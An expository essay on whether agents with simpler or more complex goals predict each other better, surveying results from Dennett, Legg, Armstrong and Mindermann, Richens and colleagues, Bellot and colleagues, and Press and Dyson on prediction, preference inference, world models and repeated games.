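# How well agents with simple and complex goals model each other

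## The question and the ideas it needs

An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, or a program that sets prices. When two agents interact, each forms an expectation of what the other will do, and one usually predicts better than the other. This difference might depend on how complex their goals are, what social experience they learned from, or how much computation they can use.

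A chess engine has one simple goal, to checkmate the opponent's king. A human opponent wants to win too, but may also want to try a new opening, get home for dinner, or avoid looking foolish in front of a friend. Nobody could list all of a person's goals and weight them correctly. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of a buyer who, even when keeping to 24 criteria, could not score a product exactly on each one or say how much each should count. People are also unaware of many of the values they act on.

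Going by goals alone, the person should be much the harder of the two to predict. Yet neither fully predicts the other. The person knows the engine's goal and still cannot name its next move. The engine, meanwhile, has no forecast of this particular person's mistakes. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of the field, describe the classic method, minimax. The program tries each of its own moves, then each possible reply, then each answer to that reply, down to some depth. It scores the positions at the end and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. The calculation treats every opponent as foolproof, which is a crude model of a person. (Programs that do predict human chess moves exist, but they learned from records of human games.)

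### What a model predicts

Albrecht and Stone define a model of an agent as a function that takes in some of the history of an interaction and returns a prediction about that agent. A model can also be implicit in a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its action in each situation. For example, a goalkeeper who has learned to dive left against a certain striker has a model of that striker, even if she could not put it into words.

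An agent's model of another agent may predict the other's goal, its next action, or only how their encounter will end. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) considered how a person playing against a chess computer could predict its moves. The person could in principle follow the program step by step, but the best programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict that way. Tracing the electricity through the circuits would be even harder. The remaining option is to take the computer's goal as given, assume that it pursues the goal well, and work out the best move. Dennett called this the Intentional stance, and he recognized that it fails if the person is worse than the computer at finding the best move.

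*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, generalises that weak point. Anyone who could predict exactly where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. So in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a weaker player cannot foresee a stronger player's exact moves. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a character with greatly amplified intelligence.

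Yudkowsky's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how someone who watches a sufficiently strong program is less sure of its actions but more sure of where they will lead. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves at every turn, and a second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The observer's forecast for each turn is the same for both players, yet the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An odd move from Deep Blue suggests a strength that the observer missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

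To predict the result, the observer needs to know the agent's goal and trust its competence. Yudkowsky, in *Belief in Intelligence*, compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot guess a single turn but confidently expects to reach the airport, knowing that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads.

A strong agent is sometimes predictable. In a very simple, closed game such as noughts and crosses, an observer may know the best play, so a strong player's moves hold no surprises. An observer can also predict the limits of an agent that works in a narrow domain. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. The same is true to some degree of any narrow optimizer, a system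 that pursues one simply stated objective in a limited domain.

A reader commenting on Arbital's entry on Vinge's Principle fairly objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by running its calculations by hand on paper, though the reader grants that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. The person can't predict the moves in practice because they lack compute, meaning computation used to train an agent or choose a move, even though they have the goal and the whole program.

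### Four things that "complex" can mean

People who call one agent more complex than another may have any of several quantities in mind, and these can move independently.

Goal complexity can be measured as the length of the shortest description of what an agent is trying to bring about, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) suggest in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) sets out Kosoy's formal version, which uses utility functions. These give each outcome a number according to how much an agent favours it. Roughly, an agent's goal complexity is the number of bits needed to specify the simplest utility function that describes its behaviour well. The count depends on the language or machine used for the description, so small differences mean little.

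Behavioural complexity is the length of the shortest description of what an agent does. It can be high even when the goal is simple. A test for checkmate takes a few lines of code, but the trained network inside a modern chess program can hold many millions of numbers. The short program that trained the network also describes its behaviour, but only for an observer with the compute to run it again.

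Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for goal complexity mixes these two quantities. It runs from 0 to 5, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, gets a 2. AlphaGo has a single goal, to maximise its chance of winning, and would get a 1 if it could pursue that goal directly, but it gets another point because it needs a complicated sequence of actions. On the stricter definition, AlphaGo's goal is about as simple as a goal can be.

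Goal depth is the number of sub-goals an agent must achieve in sequence. The term comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or go and alert an engineer, and the depth of the goal is that of its longest branch. Depth is different from length of description. The goal "visit every room in order" takes only a few words to describe but may have a hundred steps, whereas reaching the room that matches a forty-page specification is a single step. Depth matters because Richens and colleagues prove that agents which succeed at deeper goals must have a more accurate model of their environment. An agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need such a model.

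Finally, agents differ in how many goals they can pursue. The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that can pursue many goals. A chess engine has one goal, so the theorem guarantees nothing about what it has learned. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to less general agents, and to agents that randomise or see only part of their surroundings.

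### Prediction in games

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others and use these to predict their behavior. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) model this ability as inverse planning. The observer assumes that others plan their actions from their goals and beliefs, and works out which goals and beliefs would have made an observed action sensible.

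Once an agent has predicted what the other players will do, it can choose a best response, which in game theory is the action that gives it the most given that prediction. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round is an example. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to play paper every round. Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, for an average profit of 25 cents a round. A player who does this exploits the opponent, which means gaining from a predictable weakness in the opponent's play.

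Players are in equilibrium when none of them can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time. A player who does this needs no model of the opponent and breaks even on average against everyone, including the opponent who favors rock. A better-informed player would have won 25 cents a round from that opponent.

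So predicting better and gaining more are separate questions. Knowing an equilibrium player's exact probabilities gives an opponent no advantage. A minimax chess program beats people without modelling their habits, and poker programs have beaten professionals in a broadly similar way. A good model can still help, though. According to Albrecht and Stone, researchers recognised decades ago that real players have biases and limited computation, and that a program given knowledge of those limits could do better than minimax.

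Real players often don't play the equilibrium because they reason only a few steps ahead. The level-k rule ranks players by the number of steps: level 0 does not reason about others, and a level-k player best-responds to level k-1. Suppose many people each name a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players choose at random and average 50. Level-1 players expect this and say 33, level-2 players say 22, and equilibrium play is 0. If one level-2 player joins a crowd of level-1 players, that player predicts the crowd exactly, while everyone in the crowd wrongly expects an average of 50. All of them have the same simple goal, so a difference in goals cannot be the only reason one agent predicts another better than the other predicts it.

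### Why simple goals should be easier to work out

Still, there is a good intuition behind the idea that goals matter. An observer who infers a goal from actions can use Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how plausible the goal was before the agent did anything. If the observer favours short descriptions, simple goals start out more plausible. Goals with longer descriptions take more evidence to identify, because there are 2^L possible descriptions of L bits, and an observer with no other clues needs about L bits of evidence to single one out. A chess move chosen from 30 legal ones supplies at most about 5 bits, and usually far fewer, because many goals lead to the same move.

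Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal trade* (2017) contains an early statement of the idea. It concerns agents that cannot communicate or affect each other, and that can cooperate only if each works out what the other wants. Armstrong remarks that simple utilities are "much easier to figure out", partly because agents that start from different assumptions are all likely to think of them. Armstrong also distinguishes the complexity of a utility from the difficulty of increasing it. The remark about simple utilities is made in passing in a blog post, without proof. It applies to finding out what an agent wants, but not to predicting the agent's next move, as Deep Blue shows.

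An agent with a simple goal is not necessarily bad at predicting others. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal. Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complex motivations. Complex goals may therefore require some minimum intelligence, but this does not limit how intelligent an agent with a simple goal can be. If understanding people helped the machine count, it could come to understand them very well.

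Bostrom adds that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence. An observer could therefore predict some of what a capable agent will do without knowing its final goal, so the complexity of that goal would matter less.

Heylighen rejects Bostrom's thesis for large language models because they absorb human values along with knowledge from human text. Heylighen also argues that an intelligence without such values would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities it had to consider. Chess engines avoid this problem in a small, closed domain, but Heylighen's claim is about the open world. The point about text seems harder to dismiss. It concerns how these systems acquire knowledge, whereas Bostrom's thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. If Heylighen is right, language models acquire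 complex values and social knowledge together, so nobody can attribute their understanding of people to one without first ruling out the other.

### Three explanations

A person and a chess engine differ in their goals, what they learned from and how much they can compute, so a game between them cannot show which difference matters. A cleaner test varies one of these and holds the other two fixed.

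If goal complexity explains the gap, the agent with the simpler goal is easier to predict. When two agents have the same training, the same compute and equally deep goals, lengthening the description of one agent's goal should then make that agent harder to predict without making its own predictions of the other less accurate. Neither rival explanation gives a reason to expect this.

Social training means learning from other agents or by interacting with them, especially from people or records of people. A useful test compares two chess programs with the same goal and the same compute, one trained on human games and the other through self-play, against copies of itself. If social training is what counts, the program trained on human games should predict people better, and should lose much of its advantage against opponents unlike anyone in its records. Richens and colleagues suggest that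 social cognition might not need a social origin, since pursuing simple goals already forces an agent to learn a model of its world. But their proof uses an environment with a single agent, so applying it to the prediction of other agents is conjecture.

The compute explanation is the simplest to test. An experimenter can run two copies of one program, with the same goal and the same training, and let one search for longer before each move. The copy with more time can run through the other's whole calculation and still have time for its own, while the other copy cannot. The copy with more time should therefore predict the other's moves better, and swapping the time limits should reverse the advantage.

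## Theorems on what it takes to predict an agent

An experiment can only test agents that someone has built or recruited, while a proof can cover every agent that meets its assumptions. Some proofs show limits on how well an observer can predict an agent. Others show what an agent must know about its surroundings to succeed in them.

### Agents that defeat a predictor

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied prediction in a minimal setting. An unknown program prints an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A second program, the predictor, reads the symbols so far and guesses the next one. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and there is no limit on the time, memory or data it can use. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the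 shortest program that makes the same predictions. Any agent that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as a striker who shoots left or right, produces a sequence of this kind, provided some program could reproduce its choices.

Legg's Lemma 3.3 is that every predictor has a sequence it gets wrong at every step. A program can generate this sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the symbols printed so far, starting with none, and printing the opposite of its guess. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 first and afterwards always guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 101010..., which is easy to continue. In general, the program is the predictor plus a few lines that flip its guess, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor guesses at random, the program can estimate which symbol the predictor is less likely to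 guess and print that one, so the predictor does no better than a coin flip.

Theorem 4.3 follows. If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above n. But that sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor must have a complexity of at least about n, where "about" allows for a constant that doesn't depend on n. Roughly n bits are also enough. Legg describes a predictor that runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one that matches the data so far. However, once n is large enough, probably around 1,000, nobody can prove within a given formal system that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, even though such predictors exist.

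Lemma 3.2 shows that a simple predictor can predict some complex agents. If a sequence starts with a million random digits and then continues with zeros forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right from the first of those zeros onward. If a million random digits repeat endlessly, a short program that looks for repetition will learn to predict them. Theorem 4.3 applies to a predictor that must learn every sequence up to some complexity, so a particular complex sequence may still be easy to predict. Likewise, someone with a complicated life who takes the same bus every morning is easy to predict at the bus stop.

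Compute matters more than complexity. Legg's Lemma 6.2 describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program can print the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps, at least from some point on. The predictor runs every program of up to n bits for a limited time and copies one that fits the symbols seen so far. Any agent that acts in real time falls well within the 2^n limit, so with unlimited time and data, a simple method can learn to predict even a very complex real agent. The method is hopeless in practice because the number of programs to try doubles with every added bit.

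The diagonal argument also applies when predictors have limited time. An agent that has a copy of the predictor's program can run it and do the opposite of what it predicts, using only slightly more compute than the predictor. Of all Legg's results, this is probably the most relevant to two agents that predict each other, because it favours whichever one has enough compute to run the other. One example is the two copies of a chess program with different time limits.

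None of these results measures the complexity of a goal. Legg's sequences represent an agent's behaviour, and the agent that defeats a predictor has a very simple goal, if it has one at all, which is to do whatever the predictor does not expect. An agent with that goal can defeat a predictor of any complexity. A perfect chess player would also be simple by Legg's measure, because a short program can contain the rules of chess and an instruction to search every line of play to the end, though no computer could finish running it. An imperfect player takes longer to describe because the description must include its particular mistakes. For a person, the mistakes may well take up more of the description than the goal does.

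Legg's bound also covers agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring a reward. A learner that succeeds across a very wide range of environments must therefore be complex, even if its only goal is reward.

### How much evidence a goal takes

Goal complexity affects how much an observer must see to identify the goal. Suppose an agent has one of eight equally likely goals. A yes-or-no observation can at best halve the list, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, so the observer needs 3 bits of evidence. For example, an agent walking to one of eight rooms reveals its destination in three turns if each fork splits the remaining rooms evenly.

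Now suppose the goal consists of 20 independent yes-or-no values, each for whether the agent cares about one thing, such as price, speed or noise. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, and the observer needs 20 bits to identify the right one. Even if every choice perfectly reveals one value, the observer has to watch 20 choices.

Mistakes make both goals harder to identify. If the agent takes the option it favours only 90% of the time, a choice between two options gives the observer at most about 0.53 bits of information about the goal. The observer then needs at least 6 choices to be nearly certain of the 3-bit goal and at least 38 for the 20-bit goal. At 72% reliability, the 3-bit goal takes at least 21 choices, one more than the minimum for the 20-bit goal when the agent never errs.

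Prior knowledge has the opposite effect. Suppose the observer has met many similar agents and knows that each of the 20 values has a 90% chance of being "yes". Before a new agent has done anything, the observer's uncertainty is then about 9.4 bits instead of 20. Social training could help in this way, and the reduction is largest for complex goals, where there is most to learn.

An observer also doesn't need to know the whole goal to predict the next action. If the next choice depends on only one of the 20 values, knowing that value is enough. The bit count therefore indicates how long it takes to identify the full goal, but it is a poor guide to how well an observer can predict actions. For this reason, the experiments with artificial agents described later directly measure accuracy in inferring motives.

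### Separating goals from mistakes

The calculation with a 90% reliable agent assumes that the observer knows how reliable the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the observer does not know how well the agent pursues its goal. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function specifies how much the agent values each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the agent's skill and biases.

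Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, and show that every possible reward function still fits this behaviour. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, and it fails here. Consider a woman who plays chess fairly well but sometimes leaves her queen undefended. The natural explanation is that she wants to win and makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument supplies several rivals:

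- She wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- She wants to make exactly the moves she makes, blunders included, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid every move she makes, and always fails.

Each of these adds only a few bits to a plain description of her behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that description, because it has to reproduce the behaviour. The natural explanation seems to need more bits, since it also has to specify which moves were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann state this last claim as a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what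 people want would have to specify the size of that effect for every product. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds.

The other half of the argument is firmer. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner, the woman wants to lose but plans so badly that she usually wins. Her behaviour is the same and this explanation is about as long as the original, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether she wants to win or lose. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language for measuring length, since someone could invent one in which the natural explanation is shortest.

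This does little harm to predictions of the woman's actions. The observer in the theorem already predicts her perfectly, and the reversed explanation yields the same forecasts as the original in any new game. It does harm when someone acts on the inferred goal, for example by trying to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

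The ambiguity is the same for simple and complex goals, and an observer resolves it by knowing how competent the agent is. The makers of a chess engine can say what it is for and how it searches. Nobody can look up the same information about a person, so a person's goals would be harder to infer even if they were simple. Yet people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that nobody could get these assumptions from observation alone. Programs can also work from assumptions. In studies by Owain Evans and colleagues that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, a program inferred preferences and biases together, looking for specific biases such as short-sighted planning.

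If this is right, a machine that learns only from records of human behaviour could become very good at predicting what people do without ever determining exactly what they want. Social training would then help a machine predict actions more than it would help it identify goals.

### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Real observers see an agent in some situations and have to predict it in others. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can conclude about an agent's behaviour in new situations. They make assumptions that favour the observer. The agent has an internal model of causes and effects, and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility under that model. The agent is also "grounded", meaning that its model is correct about the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer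 watched it. The observer can also see the utility that the agent is maximising.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients and B for half of them. The AI then gets new patients who all take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to that level. The obvious forecast is that the AI will choose A.

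The observer can't be sure of this. The other 60% of patients in the data had a different blood pressure and may also differ in hidden ways, such as fitness. The data don't show how these patients would respond to either treatment while taking the second drug. The AI might believe that A would fail for all of them and B would work for all of them. It would then expect A to succeed for 40% of the new patients and B for 80%, and prefer B by 40 percentage points. Or it might believe the reverse, expect 100% for A and 20% for B, and prefer A by 80 points. Both beliefs are consistent with everything the observer has seen.

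Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. In this example, the observer can rule out B if the worst possible result for A is still better than the best possible result for B. Suppose that 80% of the original patients had had the relevant blood pressure, with the treatments working in the same proportions. Then A would succeed for at least 80% of the new patients and B for at most 60%, so the observer could safely predict A. The observer can rule out B only if more than two-thirds of the original patients had that blood pressure, so the new situation must have been common in the old data.

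If the observer knows that some part of the environment has changed but not how, no amount of past observation rules out any decision (Theorem 3). Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible preferences, and data about the new patients can help too. Relaxing the assumptions widens it. For example, when the AI's model of the original environment can be slightly wrong, the possible preference for B grows from 40 points to 55, and the possible preference for A from 80 to 88.

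The AI may also have learned a substitute for the intended goal. If the AI's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers by the intended measure, the limits are 64 and 82 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, there is no useful limit.

An observer who can predict the agent's actions still cannot infer some of its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can never tell from behaviour whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Behaviour does let the observer put limits on how much harm the agent believes it causes.

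The goal in the medical example is very simple, since a patient either recovers or does not, and the observer knows this goal exactly. The observer still can't predict the agent, because it doesn't know what the agent believes about cases that neither of them has seen. More compute would not help here, although it would help an observer predict Deep Blue.

### What a capable agent must know

The same questions arise for the predicting agent. According to the good regulator theorem from control theory (Conant and Ashby, 1970), anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem proves much less, because the "model" could be a rule to take the same action in every state. Their own theorem is about a model that can predict.

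They consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state in full. Taking a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state with probability P, and these probabilities never change. Someone gives the agent a goal, and it chooses its actions accordingly. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least (1−d) times as often as the best possible agent, where d is its failure rate. Theorem 1 is that anyone who can query the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

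√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−d)) )

For P = 0.5 and an agent that performs as well as possible (d = 0), goals of depth 2 give a maximum error of 0.71. This bound is uninformative, because any estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of P. At depth 51 the maximum error falls to 0.10. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one needs depth 101 for the same guarantee. The guarantee is weak for rare events. With P = 0.01 and depth 51, the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability, so an agent can be competent without knowing much about unlikely outcomes.

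The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a machine might work 70% of the time when someone presses its button. The agent has to press the button ten times, but its first action, before any presses, commits it to betting either that the machine will work at most k times or that it will work more than k times. A good agent bets on more than 3 when k is 3, and on at most 9 when k is 9. The best possible agent switches sides at k = 7, and dividing 7 by 10 gives the probability that the machine works on each press.

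An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the error grows with the failure rate. More presses allow a finer estimate. A goal with N presses has depth 2N+1, because the agent makes its first move and then, for each press, returns to the machine and gets a result. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so it applies to any design of agent. It shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

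Theorem 2 deals with myopic agents, which care only about the state that immediately follows their next action. An observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from the choices of an optimal myopic agent, because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the state it wants, not how likely. In the extreme case, all actions have the same effects and every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices fit any value of P from 0 to 1.

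Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of experience and then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices. With the deepest goals, the average error fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The experiment confirms that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices. But these agents were built with an explicit model of the environment and used it to plan, so the experiment can't show that difficult goals cause agents to form models.

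Later theorems assume less about the agent. The original theorem assumes competence at every goal of depth n (a number that grows extremely fast with n), but the proof uses only a small set of bets. Cifuentes requires competence only at goals that offer a choice between two sequences of steps, and allows agents that randomise if their failure rate is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) limits the agent's average failure rate rather than its failure rate on every goal, which is more realistic for agents that are good at most things and very bad at a few.

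### What this implies about goal complexity

Richens and colleagues measure the "complexity" of a goal by its depth, and the length of the goal's description does not appear in their bound. The theorems therefore don't show that agents whose goals take longer to describe understand the world better. By Theorem 2, an agent that only ever faces one-step goals need not know any of the probabilities, however long the descriptions of those goals are.

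The number of goals matters as much as their depth. A single bet about the machine reveals at most one bit, which is whether the agent thinks more than k successes are likely. Finding the probability takes a series of bets with different values of k. An agent with one fixed goal faces the equivalent of only one bet. A robot that only has to reach its charger can follow a memorised route and know nothing about the rest of the building. As Nayebi puts it, no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions "that are never tested by the goals". A pricing program might still have an excellent model of its customers, but these theorems give no reason to expect one.

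The theorems do apply to an opponent that follows a fixed rule, because its replies can count as part of the environment. Take the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time. Suppose an agent has goals such as "play 25 rounds in which the opponent chooses rock at most 12 times", and similar goals with other numbers. If it does as well as possible at all goals up to depth 51, its choices must reveal the opponent's probability of playing rock to within 0.10. An agent that only wants to win the next round needs to know only that paper is the best reply. So the agent with more and deeper goals must know more about the same opponent. This links goals to the ability to predict others, but not in the way the goal complexity explanation proposes.

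Richens and colleagues assume fixed probabilities, but an opponent who learns changes its probability of playing rock as it notices what the agent is doing. One possible fix is to treat the opponent's memory as part of the environment's state, but the agent can't see that memory, so the original theorem no longer applies. An opponent who has seen through a trick may also never return to its earlier state, which breaks the assumption that every state is reachable from every other.

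Nayebi's results for agents with partial information come closer, since a hidden state could include an opponent's memory, as long as that memory is finite. However, the tasks in Nayebi's proof are bets on what the agent will observe next. The proof therefore shows that an agent that bets well on its opponent's moves must keep track of whatever those bets depend on, but not that an agent must do so to win.

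*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* takes up a related case.

This 2026 paper examines what an agent must hold in memory when it has to infer from its own experience what kind of environment it is in. This is similar to predicting another agent whose behaviour is unknown but fixed. A contest between two learners is harder to analyse, because each one's behaviour depends on its predictions of the other, and because agents can track beliefs about beliefs only to a limited depth.

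## Theorems on whether the better predictor gains

In some games, the player that better predicts its opponent gains no advantage, and in others it ends up with less than that opponent.

### A guarantee that needs no model

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which states that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value. This is an average payoff that one player can secure whatever the opponent does, and that the opponent can stop the player from exceeding. To find the strategy that secures it, the player works out the worst case for every possible mix of actions and picks the mix with the best worst case. This is the chess program's minimax calculation with probabilities added, and it uses the rules and the payoffs but no information about the opponent.

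The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, and playing each move with probability 1/3 guarantees that value on average. Two-player poker programs that approximate equilibrium play rely on the same kind of guarantee.

The equilibrium strategy earns 0 a round against the opponent who plays rock half the time, while always playing paper earns 0.25. But an opponent who notices can play scissors and win every round. Mixing the two strategies does not avoid this trade-off. A player who plays paper in one round out of ten, and the equilibrium in the rest, earns 0.025 a round from the rock-heavy opponent and risks losing 0.1 a round to one who notices and plays scissors. With any such mix, the potential loss is four times the potential gain, so deviating from the equilibrium is worthwhile only if the player is more than 80% sure of facing the rock-heavy opponent and not one who will answer with scissors.

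In a two-player zero-sum game, a good model of the opponent can help a player get more than the value of the game only if the opponent departs from equilibrium play, and acting on the model usually makes the player easier to exploit. In other games, each player can still secure some payoff alone, but it may be far less than the two could get by cooperating.

### Why a longer memory may not help

The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, Ann and Bob choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but over many rounds they can reward and punish each other.

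Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that if Ann's rule depends only on the last round, Bob gains nothing from remembering more than that. Say Bob defects every third time that the two have just cooperated. Ann's next move doesn't depend on this schedule, so both players' long-run scores are the same as if Bob had defected at random a third of the time in that situation. Averaging Bob's behaviour like this after each of the four possible outcomes of a round turns any long-memory strategy into a one-round rule with the same scores.

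Others have since extended this. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) explains that a rule that looks back n rounds always has a best response that also looks back n rounds and never randomises. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) shows that if Ann's rule depends only on Bob's last n moves, Bob has a best response that depends only on his own last n moves, so he doesn't need to watch her moves once he knows her rule.

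In some games Bob needs no memory either. Suppose each player can give up 1 point to give the other player 3, and Ann plays tit-for-tat, copying Bob's previous move. Bob earns 2 points a round by always giving and 0 by never giving. According to Lesigang and colleagues, one of these two constant strategies must be a best response, so no other strategy can earn him more than 2 a round.

These theorems are about playing a best response, but Bob still has to find one. If he doesn't know Ann's rule, he may need a long record of her play to infer it. Press and Dyson note that Bob would have to play or simulate many rounds even to calculate the short-memory equivalent of his own long-memory strategy.

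### A simple rule that forces an unequal split

Press and Dyson also show that Ann can use a one-round rule to take an unfair share, whatever Bob does. In their example, she sets an "extortion factor" of 3, so her average gain above 1 point, the score for mutual defection, is three times Bob's. Her chances of cooperating after the four possible outcomes are 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0.

| Last round | Ann's points | Bob's points | Ann's chance of cooperating next | Change in her cooperation | (Ann's points − 1) − 3 × (Bob's points − 1) |
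|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only Ann cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "change" column is Ann's next chance of cooperating minus what she just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row it is 1/26 of the last column. Over a long game, Ann's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the changes must average zero. The last column must then average zero too, so Ann's gain above 1 is three times Bob's. This argument holds however Bob plays. Press and Dyson reached the same conclusion by setting a determinant to zero, so they call such rules zero-determinant strategies.

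If Bob always cooperates, only the first and third rows apply. Ann switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26, so she cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. Her average score is 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. Bob's is 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Ann's gain above 1 is 30/11 and Bob's is 10/11, which matches the factor of 3.

While Ann keeps to her rule, Bob does best by cooperating fully. If he always defects, both get 1 point a round. Ann doesn't need to predict his moves, but she does need him to look for a higher score. Press and Dyson simulated a Bob who made small changes to his strategy whenever they raised his score, against an Ann with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, he ended up cooperating fully, with 1.59 points a round to her 3.94. They didn't prove that this always happens, but found no exceptions. A perfect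 model of Ann's rule would only have helped Bob reach full cooperation sooner.

### What the other player can do

Press and Dyson think Bob has an alternative to giving in if he has a theory of mind, by which they mean only that he treats Ann as someone who may change her strategy in response to what he does. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Bob can refuse by defecting every round. He then scores 10/11 of a point less per round than if he gave in, and Ann scores 30/11 points less.

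If Ann backs down and both cooperate from then on, Bob earns 12/11 a round more than he would have by accepting. He would recover the losses from a hundred rounds of refusal in about 84 rounds. But if Ann has fixed her rule and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing achieves nothing. Bob can already predict how Ann will respond to each outcome, but he also needs to know whether she might still change her rule.

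This doesn't contradict the theorem about memory, which assumes that Ann's rule never changes. If she would relent after a hundred refusals, her behaviour depends on more than the last round. In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Shulman (2012) suggests describing Bob's reply as one strategy with a very long memory, without referring to minds.

Refusing doesn't require a theory of mind either. Bob can play tit-for-tat, mechanically copying Ann's last move, which keeps their long-run scores equal. Ann's rule makes her score exceed 1 by three times as much as Bob's does. Both conditions hold only if each player scores 1 point a round, whereas a fair rule could have earned Ann 3.

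Shulman also describes a computer tournament in which Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin entered an extortionate rule with a factor of 2. The rule won more matches than any other strategy except constant defection, but had the second-lowest points total. It often outscored its opponent, but both players scored low in those matches.

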